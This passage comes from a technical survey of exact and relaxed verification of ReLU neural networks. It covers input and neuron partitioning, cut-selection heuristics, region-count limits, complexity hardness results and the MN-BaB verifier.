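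No finite number of boxes gives an upper bound of exactly 1. One box must contain the corner (1, 1). If that box has sides of length a and b, the same calculation gives an upper bound of 1 + ab/(a + b). This exceeds 1 however short the sides are, because the box always contains inputs on both sides of the diagonal. A single cut along x₁ = x₂ makes the neuron stable on both parts, so the linear program is exact on each.

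With P1, axis cuts can be enough even where neurons remain unstable. For the two-input network where P1 returned [0, 2] instead of [1, 2], cuts at x₂ = −⅓ and x₂ = ⅓ divide the square into three boxes. In the bottom box v₂ is never positive, so the hidden image is the segment from (0, 0) to (2, 0). In the top box v₁ is never positive, so the image is the segment from (0, 0) to (0, 2). In the middle box neither v₁ nor v₂ exceeds 1, so the flattened parts stay inside the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), which is the whole image.

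P1 is therefore exact on all three boxes, and three is the fewest pieces possible for this network. On the same boxes, the triangle relaxation returns [⅓, 2] overall. It is exact on the top and bottom boxes, but in the middle box it allows points where u₁ and u₂ are too large together. Requiring convex images therefore leaves more freedom in where to cut than requiring stable neurons, but finding boxes like these requires knowing the shape of the images.

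### What a cut does to the linear program

*Partition-Based Convex Relaxations for Certifying the Robustness of ReLU Neural Networks* (Anderson, Ma and colleagues, 2021) analyzes partitions for the linear program with the triangle relaxation. Their journal version, *Towards Optimal Branching of Linear and Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Robustness* (2025), presents the approach as a form of branch and bound.

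They first show that cutting the region never loosens the bound. The upper side of a neuron's triangle is the chord of the graph of ρ between l and u. On a part of the region, the neuron's input covers a smaller interval, so the chord is shorter. Because ρ is convex, the shorter chord lies on or below the longer one. The two lower sides of the triangle do not change, so the new triangle lies inside the old one. The linear program for each part therefore maximizes over a subset of the original points, so its maximum cannot be higher.

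A cut may also not reduce the error at all, for example if it splits the region along a direction that has little effect on the output. But the error does go to zero if the parts keep shrinking in every direction, as *Tightened Convex Relaxations for Neural Network Robustness Certification* proves for networks with one hidden layer. For example, the boxes for the maximum have an error of h/2, which goes to zero only as h does.

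Cutting along neuron boundaries can remove the error in finitely many steps. In a network with one hidden layer, let wᵢ be the i-th row of the weight matrix, with any constant term included. Neuron i changes sign on the flat surface wᵢ·x = 0. Anderson and colleagues cut the region along all n of these surfaces, which produces up to 2ⁿ parts. Every neuron is stable on each part, so the largest of the linear-programming bounds is the true maximum. Solving up to 2ⁿ linear programs is impractical unless n is small, so they treat this partition as a guide to good cuts.

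### Choosing a single cut

A partial partition uses only some of these surfaces. To choose the most useful one, Anderson and colleagues bound the error that each neuron can cause.

Suppose the network computes zᵢ = ρ(wᵢ·x) for each neuron, and the verifier wants the maximum of c₁z₁ + … + cₙzₙ. If cᵢ is negative, the linear program makes zᵢ as small as it can. The lower sides of the triangle coincide with ρ, so this neuron adds no error. If cᵢ is positive, the program makes zᵢ as large as it can, and zᵢ can exceed the true output by at most −uᵢlᵢ/(uᵢ − lᵢ), the height of the triangle above the bend. The total error is therefore at most

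the sum over all neurons of ρ(cᵢ) · (−uᵢlᵢ)/(uᵢ − lᵢ).

Anderson and colleagues obtain this formula by assuming that the linear program and the true problem reach their maxima at the same input, which they expect to be roughly true in practice. Without the assumption, their general bound is larger and depends on the distance between the two inputs. The assumption is unnecessary for one hidden layer, because at the input where the linear program reaches its maximum, its value exceeds the network's output by at most the sum above, and that output cannot exceed the true maximum.

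A cut along wᵢ·x = 0 sets lᵢ to 0 on one part and uᵢ to 0 on the other, which removes the i-th term on both parts. By this measure, the best cut is along the boundary of the neuron with the largest term. Finding it takes one short calculation per neuron and no extra linear programs.

For example, suppose a network has three neurons:

| Neuron | Interval of its input | Coefficient cᵢ | Largest possible error |
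|---|---|---|---|
| A | [−1, 1] | 1 | 0.50 |
| B | [−0.1, 1] | 3 | 0.27 |
| C | [−1, 1] | −2 | 0 |

The rule cuts along neuron A's boundary, which lowers the bound on the error from 0.77 to 0.27. Neuron B has a larger coefficient, but its triangle is so flat that it contributes less to the bound. For the maximum of two numbers on a box of side h, the only unstable neuron has l = −h and u = h, so the formula gives h/2, which equals the error found above.

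The rule minimizes a bound on the error, so the cut it selects may not minimize the actual error. Anderson and colleagues describe finding the two-part split that minimizes the actual error as NP-hard, but their proof covers the more general problem of choosing a given number of first-layer neurons to cut along. They reduce to it from the Min-K-Union problem, which is to choose K sets from a collection so that their union is as small as possible. The chosen sets correspond to the neurons left uncut, because the triangles of those neurons cause the remaining error.

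If only one cut is allowed, a verifier can try every neuron and solve two linear programs for each, or 200 programs for 100 neurons. Choosing several cuts is harder because there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 neurons out of 100.

Anderson and colleagues suggest two ways to make more than one cut. A verifier can take the p neurons with the largest terms and cut along all their boundaries, which gives up to 2ᵖ parts. Or it can make one cut, find the part with the higher bound, recompute the intervals there and apply the rule again. The second method adapts to each part, because a neuron that matters on one side of a cut may be stable on the other.

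### The Iris experiments

Anderson and colleagues tested the rule on a classifier for the Iris data set, which contains measurements of flowers from three species. The network had four inputs, three outputs and a single ReLU layer, and classified 97% of test examples correctly. They took ten inputs and let each measurement change by up to 0.1. If the maximum of the objective is negative, no such change alters the classification.

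For each input, they computed the bound from one linear program without a cut, then the bound from a two-part split along each of the three rows of the weight matrix. They also searched for the true maximum with a local optimizer from five starting points, which gives a useful comparison but doesn't prove that the value found is the maximum.

The cut that the rule ranked first gave the tightest of the four linear-programming bounds at all ten inputs, and only this cut certified the classifier. The cut ranked second gave the second-tightest bound, and the third gave the same bound as no cut. Cutting raised the average time from 0.26 to 0.48 seconds because each of the two parts needs its own linear program.

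This is a favourable case for a single cut, because Anderson and colleagues define the classification objective as one output minus another, so only one of its coefficients is positive. The sum above then has just one term, and cutting along the boundary of the corresponding neuron makes the linear program exact. The experiment confirms that choosing the right neuron matters, but it provides little evidence about networks in which many neurons contribute to the error.

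With an added layer of five neurons, the rule's cut still gave the tightest bound. But the error exceeded the formula's worst-case value at a few inputs, because the formula holds only for networks with one hidden layer.

Larger networks with random weights are a harder test. On twelve such networks, each with a hidden layer of 100 neurons and between 5 and 100 inputs, one cut lowered the linear-programming bound by between 0% and 8.3%. Anderson and colleagues describe the reduction as a relatively constant 5 to 10%, but it reached 5% on only seven of the twelve networks.

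They then varied the depth of networks with 5 inputs, 5 outputs and 10 neurons per hidden layer, and compared the linear program with a semidefinite relaxation. The semidefinite relaxation also constrains products of neuron values, so it keeps some of the relations between neurons. The table gives the upper bounds for four of the six depths.

| Hidden layers | Linear program, no cut | One cut | Semidefinite, no cut | One cut |
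|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.16 | 7.03 | 4.70 | 4.65 |
| 2 | 46.29 | 44.89 | 2.42 | 1.94 |
| 3 | 626.96 | 626.96 | 36.29 | 34.36 |
| 6 | 326,743.55 | 326,743.34 | 3,245.41 | 3,050.69 |

For the linear program, the gain drops from 31% with one hidden layer to 3% with two and almost nothing with more. The cut fixes one neuron in the first layer, while the errors of the other neurons multiply from layer to layer. In deeper networks, the rule also has no natural coefficients cᵢ for the first layer. Anderson and colleagues used the difference between two first-layer neurons instead, picking one of them at random, so a better substitute might have produced a larger gain.

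They used axis cuts for the semidefinite relaxation. Their worst-case bound on the relaxation's error grows with the largest absolute value that any input can take, so they halved the range of the input that reaches furthest from zero. This lowers the bound on only one half, so the overall guarantee, which depends on the worse half, stays the same. In the experiment, though, the cut improved the result by 5% to 20% for networks with two or more hidden layers.

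### Choosing an input to split

Boxes are popular partly because bounding a linear expression over a box takes no optimization. For example, the maximum of 2x₁ − 3x₂ occurs at the largest x₁ and the smallest x₂. Fast verifiers rely on this when they carry linear bounds through the network and evaluate them on the input box at the end.

A neuron cut adds an inequality that such a verifier cannot use directly. On the half of the unit square where x₁ ≥ x₂, for example, x₂ − x₁ is at most 0, but its maximum over the whole square is 1. The verifier can recover the better bound by adding a multiple of the inequality. Since x₁ − x₂ is nonnegative on this half, the expression

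x₂ − x₁ + β(x₁ − x₂)

is an upper bound there for every β ≥ 0, and with β = 1 it is 0 everywhere. The method β-CROWN adds one such multiplier for each neuron cut and searches for good values.

Axis cuts usually split an input's range at its midpoint, so the remaining choice is which input to cut. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) describe two rules in use in *Closing the Loop*. The simpler rule cuts the longest side of the box. The other estimates how much each cut would improve the bound, typically from the coefficients of the linear bound the verifier has already computed.

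For example, if that linear bound is 10x₁ + 0.1x₂ and the sides have lengths 1 and 2, the first rule cuts x₂. But the bound varies by 10 along x₁ and by only 0.2 along x₂, so the second rule cuts x₁.

Cutting the longest side can be a poor choice even when both inputs matter equally to the function. For max(x₁, x₂) on the unit square, a first cut at x₂ = ½ leaves an upper bound of 1.33 on the upper half. The longest side of that half runs along x₁, and cutting it lowers the overall bound to 1.25. Cutting x₂ again instead, at ¾, lowers the bound to 1.2. Multiplying each side's length by its coefficient in the linear bound does not identify the better cut either, because both products equal ⅓.

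### Few inputs and many

An input cut slightly narrows the intervals of many neurons, while a neuron cut is guaranteed to remove the error only of the neuron it splits. The error formula for one hidden layer allows a rough comparison of the two.

Suppose a network has d inputs, each in [−1, 1], and n neurons that all have the same positive coefficient. Let every weight be 1/d or −1/d, so each neuron's input ranges over [−1, 1]. Cutting one network input at 0 narrows each of these intervals to [−1, 1 − 1/d] or its mirror image. This shrinks every term in the bound on the total error, and therefore the bound itself, by a fraction 1/(2d − 1). A neuron cut removes one of the n equal terms, which shrinks the bound by a fraction 1/n.

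With four inputs, one input cut lowers the error bound by a seventh, which is better than a neuron cut when more than seven neurons are unstable. A 28 × 28 image of a digit has 784 inputs, so one input cut lowers the bound by only 1/1,567. Halving the range of every input takes 16 boxes with four inputs and 2⁷⁸⁴ with 784. This comparison is only a rough guide, because real weights are far from equal and a neuron cut can narrow other intervals too. For image classifiers, Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, split on the sign of a ReLU's input and tested their method on 690 problems with networks for MNIST and CIFAR10.

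Control problems often have few inputs, because a controller may read only a handful of quantities such as position and speed. This is true of the collision-avoidance networks on which Zhou, Chavez and colleagues split the input box. In a neural feedback system, a network repeatedly reads a machine's state and sets its controls, so the verifier has to bound the states over many time steps. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) replaced an earlier semidefinite method with faster linear bounds and used part of the time saved to partition the set of starting states. The resulting bounds were five times less conservative and took 150 times less computation.

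CLIPPER, a verifier by Akinwande and colleagues, can split a neuron in the controller or cut the range of a state variable, either at the start or at a later time step. It scores each option by how strongly the final bound responds to it and takes the highest-scoring one. On a 2025 competition suite of 12 control problems with 2 to 12 state variables, it never split a neuron.

This is partly because the equations of motion in these problems are mostly nonlinear and need relaxations of their own, and Akinwande and colleagues found that most of the error came from those relaxations. One problem has a simple car model with four state variables and a controller with 500 ReLU neurons. Only seven neurons were unstable in the first pass over all the time steps, so there was little for neuron cuts to remove. By the rough count above, four inputs and seven neurons would be a tie. The result shows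 that cutting states works well for such systems as a whole, but it is weaker evidence about how to cut the network alone.

They also compared cutting states only at the start with cutting them at later time steps as well. Both versions stopped after producing 96 parts.

| Problem | Cuts allowed | Time (seconds) | Volume of the final set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | starting state only | 86.1 | 7.39 × 10⁻⁶ |
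| Car | any time step | 107.9 | 5.40 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Attitude control | starting state only | 2,272 | 4.53 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Attitude control | any time step | 2,619 | 2.71 × 10⁻⁷ |

Cutting at later steps reduced the final set's volume by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7 and took 15% to 25% longer. A cut at a later step acts directly on the variables that enter the next relaxation. A cut on the starting state affects those variables only through the steps in between, so its effect can fade, as the effect of a first-layer cut did in the deeper random networks.

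An emergency braking system that uses camera images was harder to verify. A second network generates the image from the distance to an obstacle and four bounded variables, so the verification problem has few inputs but a large convolutional network. Earlier work had left 3,868 combinations of distance and speed undecided. Akinwande and colleagues settled 1,116 of them, partly with an argument from the physics of braking that doesn't require analyzing the network. They expect the remaining 2,752 to also require cuts on the controller's neurons. CLIPPER supports such cuts, but its scoring rule did not select any here either.

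## What exactness costs: number of pieces and work per piece

The total computation for exact bounds is the number of pieces times the work on each piece. If every neuron must be stable on each piece, each bound takes only one linear program per piece, but there may be a huge number of pieces. If only the images must be convex, a single piece may be enough, but bounding it with P1 can be as hard as the original problem.

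### Counting the pieces on which every neuron is stable

Suppose a network has d inputs and one hidden layer of n neurons. Each neuron changes sign across a flat surface in the input space, and these n surfaces divide the space into the stable pieces.

With two inputs, the surfaces are lines. The k-th line crosses the earlier lines at no more than k − 1 points. These points divide it into at most k parts, and each part cuts one existing region in two. Ten lines therefore produce at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 56 regions. Ten neurons have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sign patterns, so at least 968 of them match no region.

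The same argument works in d dimensions. Let R(n, d) be the largest possible number of regions. A new surface has d − 1 dimensions, and the earlier surfaces cut it into at most R(n − 1, d − 1) parts, so

R(n, d) = R(n − 1, d) + R(n − 1, d − 1).

The solution is

R(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i neurons out of n.

| Neurons | Inputs | Most regions | Sign patterns |
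|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 56 | 1,024 |
| 100 | 2 | 5,051 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| 100 | 5 | 79,375,496 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| 100 | 10 | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| 100 | 784 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

At one millisecond per linear program, 79 million regions take about 22 hours, and 1.9 × 10¹³ regions take more than 600 years. When there are at least as many inputs as neurons, every sign pattern can have a region, so the formula does not reduce the count for a 784-pixel image of a digit. In practice, n is the number of unstable neurons on the input region, which can be much smaller than the width of the layer.

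Each additional hidden layer multiplies the limit on the number of regions. Within each region of the first layer, the inputs to the second layer's neurons are affine functions of x, so those neurons also change sign across flat surfaces and cut the region into at most R(n, d) parts. With ten neurons per layer and two inputs, the limit is 56 regions for one hidden layer, 3,136 for two and 175,616 for three. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, give the growth as n^((ℓ−1)d), where ℓ includes the output layer, so the network has ℓ − 1 hidden layers.

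Every stable piece has convex images, so these limits also hold for the number of pieces that a partition with convex images needs. The number it actually needs can be much smaller, even with a single input. For example, let

g(t) = 1 − |2t − 1|,

which rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of [0, 1] and falls back to 0 on the second. A hidden layer with two neurons can compute it. If a network applies g twenty times in a row, its output goes up and down so often that [0, 1] splits into 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 stable pieces, although the network has only 40 neurons.

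Each application of g maps [0, 1] onto [0, 1], and the next affine map turns this interval into a line segment. The image is therefore convex after every affine map, and P1 returns the exact range [0, 1] without any cuts. The triangle relaxation also returns [0, 1] here, but a verifier that uses it and keeps splitting until every neuron is stable would still process all million pieces.

### Why a much faster exact method is unlikely

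Froese and colleagues give an algorithm based on this count. Like the exact reachability methods described earlier, it splits the input region layer by layer wherever a neuron changes sign. It then solves one linear program per piece to find the exact maximum. The running time is n^((ℓ−1)d) times a polynomial in N, the number of bits needed to encode the network and the input region.

For a fixed number of inputs and layers, the number of regions grows polynomially with the number of neurons, but the exponent increases with both inputs and layers. With one hidden layer, doubling the neurons multiplies the number of regions by about 4 if there are two inputs and by about 1,000 if there are ten.

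A better algorithm might confine the effect of d to a separate factor. For example, with n = 100 and d = 10, 2ᵈ · n² is about ten million, whereas nᵈ is 10²⁰. A problem is called fixed-parameter tractable if it has an algorithm of this type, in which the exponent of the input size does not depend on the parameter. Some questions about ReLU networks are fixed-parameter tractable. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) gives an algorithm that checks whether a ReLU layer ever maps two different inputs to the same output, with a running time of (d + 1)ᵈ times a polynomial in the input size.

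Verification probably has no fixed-parameter algorithm in the number of inputs. Froese, Grillo and colleagues prove that it is W[1]-hard in that number, even with one hidden layer. A fixed-parameter algorithm for it would therefore give one for every problem in a large class called W[1], which most researchers believe is impossible. W[1] is the first in a series of classes, W[1], W[2] and so on, each containing the one before. Verifying a network with h hidden layers is hard for the h-th class, so extra layers appear to make the problem harder by more than the added regions alone would.

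A second result shows how fast the exponent has to grow, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This hypothesis is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "a or b or not c". Trying every choice for v variables takes about 2ᵛ steps. Better algorithms reduce the base, but under the hypothesis no algorithm can make the exponent grow more slowly than in proportion to v. This is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, which would still allow a running time such as 2 to the power √v.

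Under this hypothesis, Froese and colleagues show that for any exact method for networks with a fixed number of layers, the exponent of N must grow at least in proportion to d. A better method might reduce n^d to n^(d/2), for example, but not to n^√d. They conclude that enumerating the regions is essentially optimal.

The proof turns a question about graphs into a network. The question is whether a graph whose vertices have k colours contains k vertices, one of each colour, that are all connected to each other. The network has one input per colour, and each vertex has its own whole number. One group of neurons adds 1 to the output when the input for a colour equals the number of a vertex of that colour. Another group adds 1 when the sum of two inputs equals the sum of the numbers of two vertices joined by an edge. Each contribution is a narrow spike built from three ReLUs.

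Each sum must identify one edge, so the construction uses numbers whose pairwise sums all differ, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. For example, suppose a red, a blue and a green vertex have the numbers 1, 2 and 4. The input (1, 2, 4) produces three spikes for the vertices. If all three edges are present, it produces three more spikes, for the sums 3, 5 and 6, so the output is 6. If one edge is missing, no input gives an output above 5.

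In general, the maximum is k + k(k − 1)/2 if the k vertices exist and at least 1 lower if they do not. The network has k inputs, so an exact method whose exponent grows slowly would find such groups of vertices faster than the hypothesis allows.

Accepting an approximate answer doesn't avoid the problem. In the example, subtracting 5 from the output makes the maximum 1 if the three vertices exist and at most 0 if they don't. Any method that approximates the maximum within a constant factor, however large, can tell these cases apart. Froese and colleagues prove this for the maximum over a box, the usual input region in verification.

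Depth alone can also make verification hard. A network with one input and one hidden layer of n neurons has at most n + 1 regions, so exact bounds are easy to compute. But a single number can encode many choices, as 472 encodes 4, 7 and 2 in its digits, and a deep network can extract them. Froese and colleagues build a network whose first hidden layers extract such digits one at a time and whose later layers check whether the choices satisfy a logical formula. Verification is therefore NP-hard even with one input if the number of layers is unlimited. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the exponent in the running time must also grow in proportion to the number of layers.

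These lower bounds apply to the problem itself, so they hold for every exact method, including partitioning the input region into pieces with convex images. If such a partition has few pieces for one of the hard networks, then finding, checking or bounding those pieces must take a long time. But these are worst-case bounds, and a particular network may be much easier. For example, P1 is exact on the maximum network from earlier sections with one piece and little work.

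### Hard networks with random noise

The hard networks above have carefully chosen weights, and each spike depends on three neurons cancelling exactly outside a narrow interval. Trained networks are unlikely to contain such exact cancellations. If the difficulty depended on them, a small random change to every weight might make the network easy to verify.

Researchers test this kind of idea with smoothed analysis. An adversary picks the worst instance, random noise changes its numbers slightly, and we measure the algorithm's average running time over the noise. This helped explain why the simplex method for linear programs is fast in practice even though it can be very slow in the worst case.

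*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that exact verification remains hard in general even after adding small random noise to a network's parameters. The networks have one hidden layer, a box as input region and base weights between −1 and 1. Every weight and bias receives Gaussian noise of standard deviation 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005. If an exact verifier had polynomial expected running time on all such networks, randomized algorithms could solve every NP problem in polynomial time with a small chance of error. Most researchers consider this about as unlikely as P = NP.

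The network encodes a 3-SAT formula with four ReLUs per clause. Inputs of 0 and 1 stand for false and true. Three ReLUs each add ⅓ to the output if their term in the clause is true, and the fourth subtracts 0, ⅓ or ⅔ when one, two or three terms are true. A satisfied clause therefore contributes ⅓ and an unsatisfied one contributes 0. Soltanalian proves that inputs between 0 and 1 cannot produce a higher output than the best assignment of 0s and 1s. The maximum output for m clauses is then (m − u)/3, where u is the smallest number of clauses that an assignment can leave unsatisfied.

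The maximum outputs for the two possible answers must be far enough apart that noise rarely confuses them. It is already NP-hard to distinguish formulas that some choice satisfies completely from formulas in which every choice leaves at least a tenth of the clauses unsatisfied. A threshold halfway between the two cases is at least m/60 away from the true maximum in both. The noise can also shift the output in proportion to m, but at this noise level the shift is almost always smaller than the margin, and the probability that it changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8).

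A simulation shows why the margin has to grow. Soltanalian joined up to 128 copies of a small network and measured the noise level at which his guarantee still held half of the time. That level stayed at about 0.0011 when every copy added to the margin, but fell from 0.0012 to 0.0000085 when only one did, because the number of noisy weights grew while the margin stayed fixed.

In the theorem, an adversary still chooses the network before the noise is added, so the result does not show that trained networks are hard to verify. It also does not rule out fast methods when there are few inputs or few unstable neurons, which is consistent with the region counts above.

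### When one piece is as hard as the whole problem

Soltanalian's networks and those built from coloured graphs have one hidden layer and a single output. The output range of such a network is an interval, so P1 is exact with one piece. Finding the exact bounds is still hard, so the difficulty must be in computing P1.

A simpler construction from the 2024 paper by Froese and colleagues makes this easier to see. Take a graph with a weight wᵢⱼ on each edge, and let the network compute

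f(x) = the sum of wᵢⱼ · |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all edges,

with one input per vertex and two ReLUs per edge. If every input is 0 or 1, the inputs divide the vertices into two groups, and f is the total weight of the edges between the groups. This total is the weight of the cut.

Inputs between 0 and 1 cannot give a higher value than the heaviest cut. If we choose a threshold at random between 0 and 1, then round each input up if it exceeds the threshold and down otherwise, the threshold separates xᵢ from xⱼ with probability |xᵢ − xⱼ|. So f(x) is the average weight of the resulting cuts, and at least one of them weighs f(x) or more. The maximum of f over the box [0, 1]ⁿ is therefore the weight of the heaviest cut. When some weights are negative, deciding whether any cut has a positive weight is NP-complete.

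Proving that f ≤ 0 on the whole box, the complementary problem, is coNP-hard. If the property is false, an input with f > 0 proves it and is quick to check, but no short proof is known that works in general when the property is true. Earlier hardness proofs needed either more outputs than inputs or an unlimited number of layers.

Shrinking the input region does not help in the worst case either. Since f(λx) = λf(x) for every λ ≥ 0, if f is positive anywhere, it is also positive at inputs arbitrarily close to 0. Froese and colleagues adjust the biases to move this point from 0 to the inside of any given region. The problem is therefore equally hard on every region that contains a small ball, however little each input is allowed to change.

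Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm computes P1's constraints for every network with one hidden layer, even if the input region is a box and one piece is enough. Linear programs can be solved in time polynomial in the number of bits that describe them, so such an algorithm would let us find the heaviest cut in polynomial time. Finding the heaviest cut is NP-hard.

The smallest interesting case is a graph with three vertices and three edges of weight 1. No cut contains more than two of the edges, so the maximum of

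f = |x₁ − x₂| + |x₂ − x₃| + |x₁ − x₃|

is 2. The triangle relaxation returns 3, because at x = (½, ½, ½) it allows all six neurons to output ½. The network has six stable pieces, one for each order of the three inputs. Branch and bound with the triangle relaxation has to separate all six before every piece has an upper bound of 2. P1 needs no splits, but it has to find a constraint that involves all three edges. A relaxation that considers the neurons of only two edges at a time still returns 3.

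For a graph with ten vertices and an edge between every pair, the network has 90 neurons and 10! = 3,628,800 stable pieces. The heaviest cut has five vertices on each side and contains 25 of the 45 edges. A relaxation can tighten the upper bound by taking the exact convex hull for every set of s vertices, which means constraining s(s − 1) neurons jointly.

| Vertices per set | Neurons per set | Upper bound on f |
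|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 45 |
| 3 | 6 | 30 |
| 5 | 20 | 27 |
| 7 | 42 | 25.7 |
| 9 | 72 | 25 |

These values follow from the symmetry of the graph. For example, a cut contains at most 6 of the 10 edges between any five vertices. Averaging over all sets of five shows that f is at most 0.6 × 45 = 27. Giving every edge the value 0.6 satisfies all the constraints, so the maximum is 27.

Sets of three vertices remove three quarters of the error, but removing all of it takes sets of nine, each containing 72 of the 90 neurons. The smaller sets are enough to prove that f is at most 32 without splitting. To find the exact maximum, a verifier has to compute much larger hulls or split the problem.

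No fixed group size is enough for every network. Suppose 101 vertices form a ring whose edges all have weight 1. Since 101 is odd, at most 100 edges can cross any cut. But if we leave out any one edge, the other 100 can all cross the same cut. A constraint on fewer than 101 neurons leaves out at least one edge, so it cannot rule out the value 101. The relative error is small here, but the example shows that exact bounds can depend on a relation between neurons from every part of a layer.

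### Tighter bounds and fewer subproblems in practice

A verifier can choose how much computation to use on each subproblem, with relaxations ranging from separate triangles to P1. Each level of splitting can double the number of subproblems, so closing every path s levels earlier reduces their number by a factor of up to 2ˢ. If a tighter relaxation takes ten times as long per subproblem, it has to save about four levels on a typical path to be worthwhile. It may do so easily on networks where each split improves the bounds only slightly.

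This was the reasoning behind MN-BaB, the verifier presented in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*. Quick bounds and many splits had worked well on small networks with few unstable neurons, but each split simplified the problem less on larger networks and on those whose training had not made them easy to verify. MN-BaB therefore adds PRIMA's approximate joint constraints when it computes bounds during branch and bound.

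Like the fast verifiers in the previous section, MN-BaB carries linear bounds through the network instead of solving a full linear program. It starts with a linear expression in the last layer and works backwards, replacing each layer's outputs with linear bounds in terms of that layer's inputs.

The joint constraints enter through multipliers, in the same way as the neuron cuts of β-CROWN in the previous section. The graph with three vertices shows how this works for an upper bound. Let

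S = ρ(x₁ − x₂) + ρ(x₂ − x₃) + ρ(x₃ − x₁),

and let S′ be the sum of the other three neurons. Both sums are at most 1, and f = S + S′. For any γ ≥ 0, adding the nonnegative quantities γ(1 − S) and γ(1 − S′) to f gives the valid bound

f ≤ (1 − γ)f + 2γ.

The triangle relaxation bounds the f on the right by 3, so the upper bound is 3 − γ for γ between 0 and 1. This bound falls from 3 at γ = 0 to the exact value of 2 at γ = 1.

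MN-BaB searches for good multipliers by gradient ascent on a graphics processor. Poor multipliers loosen the bound but never make it invalid, so the verifier can stop the search at any time. To save memory, it shares one set of parameters among all the neurons of a layer when computing their intermediate bounds.

The multipliers also help to choose the next split. A positive multiplier after the search indicates that its constraint is limiting the bound. MN-BaB scores each neuron based on how strongly it enters such constraints, and prefers to split those with high scores. A second rule adjusts the expected improvement from a split for the time the split is likely to take.

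On challenging networks, MN-BaB raised the share of certified inputs by up to 28% over earlier verifiers. This reported gain reflects the whole system, including the new rules for choosing splits, so it does not show how much the joint constraints contributed by themselves.

MN-BaB is the exception, noted earlier, to the statement by Mao and colleagues that existing methods bound subproblems with single-neuron relaxations. Its lower-bound formula includes multipliers for both the joint constraints and the splits that define a subproblem, so the bound on a subproblem can use both. In their review of related work, Mao and colleagues describe MN-BaB as applying multi-neuron relaxations before branch and bound, which may explain the statement. They could accurately say that MN-BaB does not use P1, since it uses PRIMA's constraints, which are a looser version of P1.

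Generating joint constraints for every group of neurons would take too long on a large network, since 1,000 unstable neurons form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. Shmuel and Katz's method from May 2026 therefore constrains only the few neurons that splitting heuristics select. A neuron worth splitting probably causes much of the error, so it is also a sensible candidate for a joint constraint.

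Marabou solved more queries in less time with these constraints, so the constraints probably saved more work than they added. But the comparison is with an earlier version of Marabou and covers small images of digits. It does not show that joint constraints would speed up a verifier that computes basic bounds much faster, because each added constraint increases that verifier's running time by a larger proportion.

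The results for both systems support the general idea that tighter bounds can reduce the number of splits, but they do not test Mao and colleagues' comparison of partition complexities. That comparison assumes P1 and a rule that closes a subproblem when its images are convex, and neither MN-BaB nor the extended Marabou checks images for convexity. Like other practical verifiers, MN-BaB closes a subproblem based on the sign of its bound, which avoids the convexity check that can be hard to perform.

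A verifier that needs exact bounds could sometimes also avoid the convexity test by finding an input whose output equals the bound. MN-BaB already runs the network on the input that minimizes its final linear expression, to look for a counterexample. This check takes only one evaluation of the network, but it may fail even when the bound is exact, because the network may reach its minimum at a different input.
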